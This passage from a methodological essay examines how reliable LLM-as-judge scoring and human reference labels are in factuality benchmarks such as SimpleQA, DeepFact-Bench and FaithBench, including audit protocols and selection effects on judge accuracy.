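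To validate this judge, people marked which essential facts each response contained and went through responses sentence by sentence to find contradictions.

| Test of the judge | Coverage | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 72.3 | 78.2 |
| Precision when the judge fails a response | 64.6% | 63.4% |
| Recall of responses that people failed | 82.6% | 78.3% |
| Precision when the judge passes a response | 82.4% | 90.7% |
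| Recall of responses that people passed | 64.2% | 82.3% |

More than a third of the judge's failing verdicts were wrong according to the human labels. The figures imply that people passed about 56% of the validation items for coverage, while the judge passed only about 44%. For contradictions, people passed about 72% and the judge about 65%. The best model on the image questions has an accuracy of 46.9%, with a margin of 3.6 points, but that margin reflects the number of questions, not the judge's strictness. The ranking may still be right if the judge is equally strict with every model, but these overall figures can't show whether it is.

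For the questions that models answer from memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote candidate answers using search. Five other models then tried the questions without search, and the researchers kept only those where none of the five matched the candidate answer. This filter makes the test hard, but it also tends to keep questions whose candidate answer is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong and the question looks difficult.

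Human checking after the filter is therefore especially important. Three annotators checked every question and answer, and were told to look beyond the web page that came with it. They had to find a Wikipedia page that supported the answer, and another annotator reviewed any correction. But the three annotators saw the candidate answer first, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

People wrote only 328 of the 1,884 questions in the search part, but three raters checked every question, including those that a model or a database had produced. The researchers kept a question only if all three raters agreed that its answer was correct, unique, and unlikely to change within five years.

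Cheng and colleagues also used human labels to choose the judge models for the part on supplied documents, comparing several models and two prompts on 320 private responses that people had rated. The reported rates imply that 252 of these responses were grounded in the document and 68 were not. They also imply the counts in the last two columns below.

| Judge and prompt | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses rejected (of 252) |
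|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 80.9% | 56.9 | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, old prompt | 80.0% | 64.9 | 23 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt (chosen) | 75.9% | 65.3 | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5, new prompt (chosen) | 71.6% | 65.2 | 46 | 69 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy because it passed almost everything. A judge that passed every response would have reached 78.8% accuracy. Cheng and colleagues instead used macro F1 to choose two judges that caught more of the ungrounded responses but also raised more false alarms. They used two models to limit a judge's tendency to favour its own answers.

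The chosen judges passed 76.6% and 64.1% of these responses, an average of 70.3%, while people passed 78.8%, so the benchmark probably understates how often responses are grounded. Human labels show how the judges err and how large the effect is, but they can't make the judges good, and researchers still have to decide which judges to use. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a point of both chosen judges on macro F1, so on 320 responses the selection depended more on the choice of measure than on any clear difference in quality.

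### What a human label has to record

From a bare label such as "Refuted", a reader can't tell what date the verdict applies to, which sources support it, or which part of the claim is wrong. Niwa and colleagues designed JSFactCheckBench so that the label for each of its 1,913 claims comes with this information.

If no date is stated, an annotator who searches in February and a judge that searches in August can disagree even when both are right. Stating the date also changed the macro F1 of the six models tested as judges by up to 0.063, and the change was statistically significant for three of them.

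Annotators could use only pages from a list of 1,397 permitted domains, so that a label would not depend on whichever page they happened to find. Niwa and colleagues admitted a domain only if an institution outside the benchmark had already vetted it, such as the Japanese registry, which reserves certain domains for verified organisations. This makes the choice of sources reproducible, but a page on a permitted domain can still be wrong. The researchers also excluded PDFs to save time, so annotators had to mark a claim NotEnoughInfo if only a PDF could settle it.

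The annotators typically saved the web address and the passage they relied on for a Supported or Refuted label. For Refuted claims, they also marked the smallest part that would have to change to make the claim true. Anyone who doubts such a label can read the passage and check whether the annotator misread it. Without that record, a critic would have to repeat the search and might not find the same page.

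Claims that something did not happen are an exception. If a model writes that the weather agency has not announced extreme heat for April, and none of the pages mentions an announcement, annotators following the guidelines label the claim Supported and leave a comment in place of a link. That label can be no more reliable than the automated search, which supplied at most ten pages.

Using three annotators protects against one person missing something. The rules for combining their labels settled 98% of cases on factuality, and two other people discussed the rest. The check of 50 claims found 94% agreement, or three disagreements. With a sample this small, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%.

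The annotators also recorded whether each claim answers the question directly. Their labels showed that all six models, when given a long stretch of the deciding page, were less accurate on direct answers than on supplementary claims, a weakness that a single score would have hidden. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6%, but scored 77.0% on supplementary claims and only 67.0% on direct answers.

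Another result supports having people set the labels. The annotators read each claim within the full answer, as a real fact-checker would. When LLM-jp-4 received the question and answer along with the deciding passage, the share of claims it called Supported rose from 54% to 93%, although it was instructed to judge only the claim. The two commercial models changed much less, so the problem may fade as judges improve. Even so, detecting that 93% was too high required labels from outside the model.

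### Short answers and their repair

SimpleQA's answers are short, and a model can grade them well, but people still have to write the reference answers. The benchmark's history shows that people also have to maintain them.

Wei and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from a third person, and the automatic grader marked 56 of them as wrong. The researchers read all 56 and found that the grader had wrongly rejected 15. Another seven answers were incomplete, and six contradicted the source the person had cited. The remaining 28 exposed real faults in the benchmark, giving the estimate of about 3%. For instance, one question asks when John Lennon's painted Rolls-Royce appeared at an exhibition, but it appeared in two different years.

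More than a quarter of the grader's rejections were therefore mistaken, although it had made only two errors in a separate check of 300 grades. This is partly because the third person was nearly always right, so even rare mistaken rejections made up a large share of all rejections. The 3% estimate also assumes that the grader never accepted a wrong answer, because the researchers examined only the answers it rejected.

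A year later, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the benchmark from 4,326 questions to 1,000. Most of the removed questions did not have wrong answers. The researchers dropped questions that shared a source or closely resembled each other, such as many of the 119 on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They removed others because publishers had restricted the use of their web pages, or to balance topics and answer types. These steps left 1,218 questions.

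The researchers then used models with search to look for sources that contradicted the reference answers. For questions without a numeric answer, they corrected what they could and removed those that were ambiguous or had several answers. For numeric questions, a model with a code tool checked whether the sources agreed to within 5%. The two steps removed 145 questions, or 12% of those remaining.

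That is four times the original estimate of 3%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Haas and colleagues had preferred questions that three leading models all got wrong, and models are more likely to be marked wrong when the reference answer is faulty. As with the FACTS questions, selecting for difficulty concentrates the reference errors, so a benchmark builder who makes a test harder has more reason to recheck the references afterwards.

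The repairs changed the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose from 54.0% to 56.5% when the researchers removed questions with conflicting sources. It then rose to 58.4% when they replaced exact numeric answers with acceptable ranges, even though the model and the set of questions stayed the same. Finally, they removed questions that all the leading models could answer, which lowered the score to 55.6%.

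The ranges show that a reference answer can include a convention as well as a fact. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference is 2,111,578, and a model answered 2,111,532. The old grader marked this wrong, while the new one accepts anything between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157. This range is reasonable for a test of knowledge, but an odd fit for a question that asks for an exact number. An automated judge can apply such a rule consistently, but someone must first decide what the benchmark should reward.

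Haas and colleagues also improved the grader's instructions. They had it grade each response ten times with high randomness, then read the responses on which its grades varied most. This used human time efficiently and revealed several causes of confusion, including approximate numbers and hedged answers. However, the method detects only inconsistent grading, so it would miss a mistake that the grader made all ten times.

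### What human labels cost

The main objection to human annotation is its cost, but how much that matters depends on what people are labelling. A reference answer only has to be paid for once. After people wrote and checked SimpleQA's questions, any later model could be tested on them with just the grader. Correcting the benchmark was also a one-time job, and it benefits everyone who uses the new version.

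Other researchers can reuse labels on free-form answers to test any number of judges, but a new answering model makes new claims that need their own labels. Niwa and colleagues paid 14,632 US dollars for 5,856 annotations, which took 294 hours. At three annotations per claim, that is about 7.50 dollars and nine minutes per claim. If a new model answered each of the 85 questions once, with the usual 11.3 claims per answer, labelling the roughly 960 claims the same way would cost about 7,200 dollars and take 144 hours. The builders would also have to update the existing labels as facts change.

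People write a list of essential facts once for each FACTS image question, and an automated judge can then compare any model's free-form answer with it. This works well for checking whether an answer contains those facts. But an answer may also make statements that the list does not cover, and the judge must then rely on the image and common knowledge.

Defenders of human annotation can also reply that people need only label a sample. At the price Niwa and colleagues paid, 300 claims would cost $2,250. In *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve documents before answering, the automated judges accepted too many failures as successes, and even large numbers of their labels could not replace a modest amount of human annotation. That finding concerns those particular judges, and a better-calibrated one would add more.

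Cost can lead researchers to rely on automated judges even when they argue against doing so. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues against trusting judges as a source of truth, yet its benchmark has human reference labels in only 15 of 54 directories. The researchers tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 of the human ones on average, then used it to label the other 39. They admit that the rest of the paper argues against this arrangement. Their calibration gives some reason to trust the model on material like the 15 human-scored directories, but a close average there does not guarantee accurate labels in the other 39.

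## The case for labels that are audited and revised

The two positions described so far both treat a label as final, whether it comes from an automated judge or a person. Supporters of a third position think no label should be final after a single pass, because people who check hard claims only once are wrong too often. They want each reference label to be recorded with its evidence, so that anyone can overturn it with a better argument.

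DeepFact-Bench, which Huang and colleagues built on this principle, contains many such records. In one, a model had written that the PILLAR trial found in 2024 that 75% of US participants preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The expert marked the sentence contradictory because the trial registry lists the study as running until December 2025, and because the press release the model cited covers other patient groups and never mentions the trial. A reader can weigh these reasons separately. The press release is a poor source for the sentence, but the completion date proves little, since a trial can publish interim results. Anyone who found such results could reopen the label.

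Benchmark builders already correct labels, but usually late and as a separate project. For example, a year passed before a new team repaired SimpleQA. Under the third position, challenging and correcting labels becomes part of running the benchmark.

### Errors in one-pass human labels

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, looked for label errors in TRUE, a widely used collection of datasets that test whether a text is consistent with a source. Human labels should be most reliable for this kind of task, which is called grounded factuality. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets and had four language models label them, each with four differently worded prompts. They then averaged the probabilities the models gave to "consistent" and "inconsistent" and used the likelier label as the ensemble's label.

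When this verdict differed from the original label, two of the researchers independently relabelled the example without seeing either one. They then discussed the examples they disagreed on.

| Dataset | Ensemble disagrees with original label | Original label wrong | Lower bound for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
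| VitaminC (fact verification) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

In one BEGIN example, the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The text to check was "She is the nominee in 2016", and the original label was "inconsistent".

The percentages imply 182 disputes among the 640 examples. The original label was wrong in 84 of them and the ensemble in the other 98. Replacing every disputed label with the ensemble's would have made the datasets slightly worse, while having people settle each dispute removed 84 errors. The ensemble's confidence also helps decide which disputes to settle first. When the ensemble was more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels it disputed were wrong.

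The two researchers also needed each other's help. They agreed on 75.7% of the examples before their discussion, with a kappa of 0.49, and on 93.2% afterwards. Of the label changes, 69.3% were from consistent to inconsistent, typically because one researcher had spotted an error that the other had missed.

These error rates are minimums, because nobody rechecked the examples on which the ensemble and the original label agreed. Rechecking only the disagreements also favours the models, because there are only two possible labels and every correction therefore moves the reference towards the ensemble. GPT-4, one of the ensemble's members, rose from 73% to 83% accuracy on the corrected labels, and some of that rise comes from how the examples were chosen. However, the researchers did not know which label came from the ensemble, so the 84 errors they found are good evidence that the original labels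 contained mistakes.

Annotators may make such errors because they judge a text by its overall quality. A summary should count as faithful only if every sentence in it is, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people accept a summary when most of it is right. To test this, they had five open-weight models label each sentence as 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful), then combined the labels by taking either the minimum, which applies the strict rule, or the mean. If one sentence in three is unfaithful, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67.

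They then measured which of the two correlates better with the human label for the whole summary. Suppose each of *M* sentences is faithful with probability *p*, and the judge makes no mistakes. An annotator who follows the strict rule will match the minimum exactly, for a correlation of 1. The squared correlation with the mean is

*ρ*² = *M p*^(*M*−1) / (1 + *p* + … + *p*^(*M*−1))

which is always below 1. With three sentences and *p* = 0.9, *ρ* is about 0.95. If the human labels correlate at least as well with the mean as with the minimum, the annotators cannot have been following the strict rule. The argument survives some mistakes by the judge, as long as its error rate per sentence stays below a threshold that depends on the dataset.

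The mean correlated better than the minimum for all five judges on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. The clearest result came from HaluEval, where the largest judge's correlations were 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. But no annotator labelled those summaries. HaluEval's builders assumed the reference summaries were faithful and had ChatGPT write false ones. On another benchmark, AggreFact-CNN, later researchers derived many of the labels from errors that annotators had marked in particular words or sentences, so those annotators never gave an overall impression. The 95% intervals for the judges' error rates there also extend past the threshold. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that people average.

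There is better evidence that people overlook local errors. Zhang and colleagues reviewed summaries that had been labelled faithful even though all five judges had flagged the same sentence. Outside HaluEval, they confirmed that 37 of the 51 flagged sentences were unfaithful. They did the checking themselves and could see which sentences the judges had flagged, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

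The problem also occurs within single sentences. In two datasets where people had labelled every sentence separately, the researchers broke the sentences into smaller claims and inspected 20 sentences that the human labellers had passed but all five judges had objected to in some part. Nine contained a real error. One of them gave the number of a council resolution as 20-0386, while the source has 21-0386. The judges were wrong about the other eleven, so even their unanimous objections had to be checked against the source.

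### Specialists and hidden test claims

If annotators miss errors in a summary with the source in front of them, they will probably miss more when they have to find the evidence themselves. Huang and colleagues studied this with deep research reports, long documents that a model writes after searching the web. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and checking a single hard claim took hours during a pilot.

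The researchers recruited PhD students who had published in the field they would be checking, such as control theory or public health. Each student wrote six research questions, and three commercial or open research systems produced the reports. The student then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking, one from each system. About 40 sentences per report were selected for checking, mostly ones that were central to the report's argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. A sentence counted as supported only if every part of it was supported.

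The pilot suggested that collecting more labels, the usual remedy for unreliable ones, would not work here. A specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning was slower and made more mistakes on a report about retrieval, although both topics belong to the same field. Second annotators with a slightly different speciality also tended to defer to the first, which raises agreement without improving the labels.

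The researchers therefore measured the specialists directly, with micro-golds: hidden claims whose right labels they already knew. There were two kinds.

- *Unsupported claims.* The researchers took a real sentence from a report and put an error into it, following a list of mistakes they had seen research systems make. In one they swapped two papers, so that each got credit for the other's finding about antibiotic resistance in soil. In another, "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" became one in 300. In a third, they turned persistence from one of several factors in language learners' listening scores into the primary one.
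- *Supported claims.* They picked narrow claims with an explicit citation, such as a particular statistic. A model checked that the cited source supported the claim, and a person then confirmed it.

This method is easy to apply because introducing an error takes much less knowledge than establishing whether an arbitrary sentence is true. The specialists knew that the batches contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they didn't know which claims were the tests. When the researchers later revealed the micro-golds and explained how they had made them, the specialists accepted 99.3% of the labels.

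The test set has 143 micro-golds, of which 120 are planted errors. Specialists working alone judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly (60.8%). Someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%, because most of the claims are unsupported. The specialists' low score means that they were too trusting. They accepted between 33 and 56 of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 supported claims they misjudged.

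The figure is not a general error rate for expert labels, because the planted errors are meant to be hard to notice. Specialists who rely on their knowledge of the field can miss a swapped citation if they don't open both papers. The sample also seems small, since 15 test reports at three per specialist imply only five people. But the result still seriously weakens the case for treating one expert's single answer as gold, because these specialists were qualified, chose their own reports, and had money at stake.

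### Audit, then score

Huang and colleagues concluded that experts should stop producing the final label alone and should decide between competing arguments instead. Their protocol, Audit-then-Score, starts from a seed benchmark that experts have labelled in the ordinary way. Each entry holds a claim, the report it came from, the current verdict and the reasons for that verdict. A new verifier, called the challenger, then goes through these steps:

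1. It labels every claim in the benchmark and writes down its evidence.
2. Where its verdict matches the current one, nothing happens. Where the two differ, it submits its verdict and reasons as a proposal.
3. An auditor compares the proposal with the reasons on record and accepts it only if its evidence or reasoning is stronger.
4. The maintainers apply the accepted changes and publish a new version of the benchmark.
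5. Only now do they score the challenger, against the new version.

This protocol differs from ordinary benchmarking in the order of its last two steps. A verifier that is right where the benchmark is wrong gains a point if the auditor accepts its argument, whereas it would normally lose one.

The specialists acted as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger challenger each time. The researchers told them that both the challengers' verdicts and their own could be wrong, but not how good the challengers were. The first challenger was SmolAgents, a general-purpose research agent. The next two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own verifier.

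| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on micro-golds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

By the end, the specialists got 130 of the 143 micro-golds right. The gain in the last round was small but is unlikely to be due to chance in which reports the researchers chose. When they resampled the 15 reports, the 95% interval for the gain was 1.4 to 7.9 points.

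The audits also took less time than the first pass. The whole benchmark, including another 323 claims from computer science, took more than 400 expert hours, or about 25 minutes per claim. Two-thirds of the time on the test set went into round 0, the initial labelling that any expert-labelled benchmark would need. Compared with that labelling, auditing a claim took a little over half as long in round 1 and less than a third as long in rounds 2 and 3.

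A builder with less money can audit only some of the disputes. The researchers replayed the rounds with a random share of the disputes left unsettled. Auditing three-quarters of them still gave 89.5% accuracy by round 3, and auditing half gave 85.3%, but auditing a quarter gave only 76.2%.

### Experts as auditors and as labellers

The rise from 60.8% to 90.9% could mean that experts are good auditors, or merely that they copied agents that outperformed them. Huang and colleagues counted how often each combination of right and wrong verdicts occurred. The percentages match the change in round 1, and the last column converts them into numbers of claims.

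| Expert at first | Agent | Expert after the audit | Share | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

The experts and the agent disagreed on 63 claims. The experts' first labels were right on 23 of these and the agent's on 40, but after the audit the experts were right on 51. They replaced a wrong label with the agent's correct one in 32 cases and a correct label with the agent's wrong one in 4. Copying the agent throughout would have given an accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 80.4% for the audit. Experts therefore add something as auditors even when the agent is more accurate than they are.

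The benchmark and the challenger both got 16 claims wrong, which shows a limit of the protocol. Auditors see only disputed claims, so a shared error goes unnoticed until a later challenger gets the claim right.

It is less certain that the agents' evidence caused the improvement. The specialists rechecked the same claims over several rounds, and people often catch their own mistakes on a second reading. Separating the two effects would require a group that rechecked its labels without any agent, and ideally another that learned which claims were in dispute but saw no evidence. The study has neither group. The 16 shared errors, none of which an expert corrected, can't serve as a control because the protocol gives nobody a reason to reopen an undisputed claim.

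An unaided second look probably does not explain all of the improvement. In round 1, the specialists corrected 32 of the 40 mistakes that the agent had caught, which is a high rate given that they had just missed them. They also kept their own label in 19 of the 23 cases where the agent was wrong, although a bare hint that somebody disagreed would have pointed to the wrong answer in all 23. The later rounds are harder to interpret because the agents became stronger while the specialists became more familiar with the claims. Either change could explain the gain from 80.4% to 90.9%.

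Another gap is that the micro-golds contain 120 planted errors and only 23 supported claims, so the accuracy figure mostly measures whether the experts had become more suspicious. If auditing also made them reject supported claims, accuracy would hardly fall. All 13 remaining mistakes could even be supported claims that the experts rejected, which would be more than half of the 23. A more even mix would show whether auditing makes labels more accurate or only stricter.

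### A verifier scored on labels it helped to revise

Huang and colleagues use the revised labels to rank verifiers. DeepFact-Eval uses the whole report to interpret a claim, then writes several search queries and collects up to 40 sources. It has a model summarise each document, generates follow-up questions about details the summaries omit, and searches again if the evidence is still insufficient. SAFE, by contrast, relies on search snippets.

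| Verifier (with GPT-4.1) | Accuracy | Share of supported claims it passes |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% |

About 59% of the claims in the test set are supported, so a program that passed every claim would be more accurate than SAFE. SAFE tends to reject a claim when its search finds nothing, so it passes fewer than half of the supported ones. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, errs in the opposite direction by accepting sources that are merely on the same topic, and a third of the claims it passes are unsupported. DeepFact-Eval avoids both problems but costs $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims at a time lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%.

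However, DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in rounds 2 and 3, so the labels include corrections from its successful challenges. SAFE, VeriScore, FIRE and GPT-Researcher had no chance to challenge the labels. If one of them was right where the benchmark is wrong, it was marked wrong, which is the unfairness the protocol is supposed to remove.

The size of this advantage can be estimated only roughly, from the counts of expert work. If the 247 claims in round 2 were all disputes, DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 matched about 60% of the labels before the audit and 83.4% at the end. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the disputes may include disagreements between "inconclusive" and "contradictory", which the final scoring merges. Most of the accepted changes may also have been right. Still, a verifier's score can depend heavily on whether its objections could change the labels.

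The researchers have a partial answer. Nobody revises the micro-gold labels, and no other verifier did better than DeepFact-Eval on them, which is also why the researchers held no further audit rounds. DeepFact-Eval's first place on planted errors therefore looks secure, but its 14-point lead on the full test set may be overstated.

They also tested DeepFact-Eval on datasets it had not helped label. On SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with paper abstracts, it matched 84.6% of 188 labels. Specialists examined the 29 disagreements and found 12 in which the dataset's own evidence did not establish the label. One such claim is that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer", which SciFact labels as true. The abstract reports no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but a rare mutation appeared more often in patients than in healthy people.

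For the other 17 disagreements, the specialists compared the dataset's explanation with DeepFact-Eval's without knowing which was which. They sided with the dataset six times and with DeepFact-Eval four times, and could not decide on the remaining seven. Huang and colleagues extrapolate an accuracy of 94.7% from these results, but they count DeepFact-Eval as correct on all 12 badly supported labels. Crediting it with only the four disagreements where the specialists sided with it lowers the accuracy to 86.7%. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 45% of 200 labels. Specialists relabelled 30 of the disputed claims and sided with DeepFact-Eval on 28.

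Both checks cover only disagreements, so they can raise DeepFact-Eval's accuracy but not lower it. They support the argument for revision better than they support the verifier's exact score. ExpertQA's labels also came from experts, and other experts rejected nearly all of the disputed labels they re-examined.

### Handing the audit to agents

Expert auditors are expensive, and Huang and colleagues plan to use agents for most future audits. To test this, they had each of their three agents label the micro-golds alone and then decide between its own verdicts and another agent's. The result was always more accurate than the audited agent alone. It made little difference whether the stronger agent audited the weaker one or the other way round. They infer that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does, so the benchmark will improve only when better verifiers bring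 new evidence.

All three agents run on OpenAI models, two of them on the same one, and the test again consists mostly of planted errors. The result shows that agents can combine their findings, but not that they would notice mistakes they share. Agent auditors, like human ones, would also miss errors in claims that nobody disputes.

One of DeepFact-Eval's failures illustrates the risk. A report stated that some researchers had proposed training dedicated reward models to evaluate long texts. DeepFact-Eval found the cited paper, which says that another team proposed such a model, and passed the claim. The expert also checked that team's work and found that the team had used existing language models as judges and had not trained a reward model. An agent that only compared written arguments would probably accept the matching citation, because the error is visible only in the work that the cited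 paper describes.

The researchers propose several safeguards against drift. Hidden micro-golds should reveal whether the benchmark is getting worse. A verifier may trigger an audit only if it does better on the micro-golds than the benchmark's current labels do. Once updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts, about 47 of the 944 claims, human experts audit the benchmark again, in case its labels have come to reflect the habits of the agents that revise it. Every published score includes the benchmark version, and the maintainers can rescore old outputs to compare results over time.

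These rules shift human work from labelling claims to testing the process that labels them. People still produce the seed labels, write the micro-golds, and take over when the agents have changed too much. This takes far less time than checking every claim, but it makes the micro-golds more important, since they determine who may challenge a label and whether anyone notices a decline. A set of mostly planted errors would not show that a benchmark had become too strict. The maintainers would also need new micro-golds for each human check, because the specialists will have seen the old ones.

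The entry rule also has a drawback, because with the current labels at 90.9%, a verifier that scores 85% could not dispute any claim, however good its evidence. The rule is meant for future updates and was not used in the study's three rounds, for which the researchers chose the challengers in advance. If it had been, SmolAgents, at 72.7%, could have challenged only the specialists' first labels.

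## Where automated judges and human labels part

Most agreement figures are averages over a validation sample, so they may not show which kinds of items a judge gets wrong. SAFE, for example, compared well with crowd workers on general knowledge but did poorly on claims from deep research reports. A benchmark needs a judge that is accurate on hard items, remains accurate on new models, and ranks models correctly.

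### Items on which judges disagree

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* to collect hard cases of grounded factuality. They started from a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that makes hallucination detectors, which are judges that look for unsupported content. Each passage came with summaries by ten models. Five detectors, including GPT-4o, labelled the summaries, and the researchers kept passages where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then supplied the gold labels.

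GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56.3% against those labels, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4-Turbo, the best of the twelve detectors tested, reached 57.7%.

The way the researchers chose the summaries explains part of this. When two detectors give opposite labels, one of them must be wrong, so choosing disputed summaries selects for detector errors. Suppose five detectors are each right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, and a researcher keeps only the summaries on which they split three to two. The majority is right on 80% of those summaries, and any given detector is in the majority on 60% of them. Its accuracy on the selected summaries is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

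This effect applies only to the detectors used for the selection. A sixth detector with independent mistakes would still score 80%. But three versions of MiniCheck, which were not used for the selection, scored between 50.5% and 55.0%. Either detectors tend to make mistakes on the same summaries, or the human labels are unreliable. The annotators' disagreements give some reason to doubt the labels. When they worked separately, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance, and it rose only after they discussed their differences. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, ended at 0.75 for the clear cases and 0.58 once a "questionable" category was included.

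Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings hold only for challenging samples. Their scores also don't estimate how well a detector would do on ordinary summaries.

### Human-labelled examples from the same source

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested newer judges on FaithBench, excluding borderline summaries. The most accurate judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, scored 68.8%. With the same prompt, it scored 82.1% on AggreFact, an older collection of summaries. Its accuracy was therefore 13 points lower on FaithBench's hard items, even though it was not used to select them.

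In the researchers' FaithJudge method, the prompt for judging one summary includes the other nine summaries of the same article, with the errors that human annotators marked in them. This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy to 84.0%. The model flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with clear errors and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. GPT-4o improved from 65.9% to 79.5%, but the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B stayed at about 61%, so a judge has to be fairly capable to use the examples.

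Sensitivity rose with the number of examples, while specificity fell slightly. The gain in sensitivity likely occurred because models misread an article at the same few points, and the examples direct the judge to those points. If so, the gain would not carry over to another article, and people would have to label several summaries of every source text in the benchmark.

The labels for an article, like a reference answer, can be reused for any number of answering models, so the burden is smaller than it sounds. Tamber and colleagues have used theirs to rank 30 models. The method suits a benchmark with a fixed set of documents, but not open-world factuality, where each answer may contain claims that nobody has labelled.

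The test also provides little evidence about future models. The nine examples and the summary under test came from the same ten models, all released by 2024. If later models make different mistakes, the examples will lead the judge to look for the wrong errors. Even with nine labelled summaries, FaithJudge ordered 6 of the 45 pairs of models differently from the human labels. Vectara's existing leaderboard differed on 16, but it uses a larger set of articles, so the two counts are not strictly comparable.

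### Similar accuracy, different error rates

Judges also disagree with each other on ordinary claims. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) re-evaluated five judges on LLM-AggreFact, the pooled test of grounded factuality, which it divided into fourteen datasets. GPT-4-Turbo had a balanced accuracy of 76.2%, and Bespoke-MiniCheck, a smaller model trained for the task, had 77.4%. But on five of the fourteen datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either judge were flagged by both. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a model gets wrong would see rather different mistakes depending on the judge.

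Two judges can have the same balanced accuracy with opposite error rates. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-Turbo caught 53% of the unsupported claims and passed 68% of the supported ones, and Bespoke-MiniCheck had nearly the reverse. If a fifth of the claims were unsupported, GPT-4-Turbo would flag 36% of all claims, and a judge with exactly the reverse rates would flag 51%.

On TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4-Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 12.3 percentage points, while another judge with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11.2. When one unsupported claim was enough to fail the whole summary, the underestimate grew to 18.3 points and the overestimate to 21.2.

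A ranking can survive errors of this size if the judge treats every model alike. Let *π* be the share of a model's claims that are unsupported. The share that the judge flags is

flagged = *π* × sensitivity + (1 − *π*) × (1 − specificity)

This rises with *π* as long as sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, meaning the judge does better than chance. If such a judge has the same two rates for every model, it narrows the gaps between models but keeps their order, apart from sampling error.

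Judges' error rates vary with an answer's wording and the size of the model that wrote it. Godbole and Jia found that judges rely on wording shared between a claim and its source document. In summaries and long answers, judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their words from the document. They also tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased it heavily, so their scores can favor models that copy over models that paraphrase. Judges that read a long document in pieces were more likely to reject claims that combine distant parts of it. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4-Turbo as the judge overstated the error rate of small models by 7.3 points and that of large models by only 0.8.

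A judge's bias towards copying or paraphrase can change how models rank. Suppose models A and B each make 100 claims. A copies from its source and gets 20 wrong, and B paraphrases and gets 15 wrong. A judge that is lenient on copied claims and strict on paraphrased ones could rank A above B. A judge with the opposite bias could exaggerate B's lead.

| | Unsupported | Judge 1: misses | Judge 1: false alarms | Judge 1: flagged | Judge 2: misses | Judge 2: false alarms | Judge 2: flagged |
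|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 2 | 8 | 26 |
| Model B | 15 | 2 | 8 | 21 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 35 | 10 | 10 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 35 |

Both judges are right on 90% of each model's claims. Across all 200 claims, they have the same sensitivity, specificity and kappa, and both get the total number of unsupported claims right. Yet Judge 1 ranks A above B, although B makes fewer errors. Judge 2 gets the order right but reports a gap of 17 points instead of 5. Researchers can detect this problem in a validation sample only if they count misses and false alarms separately for each model.

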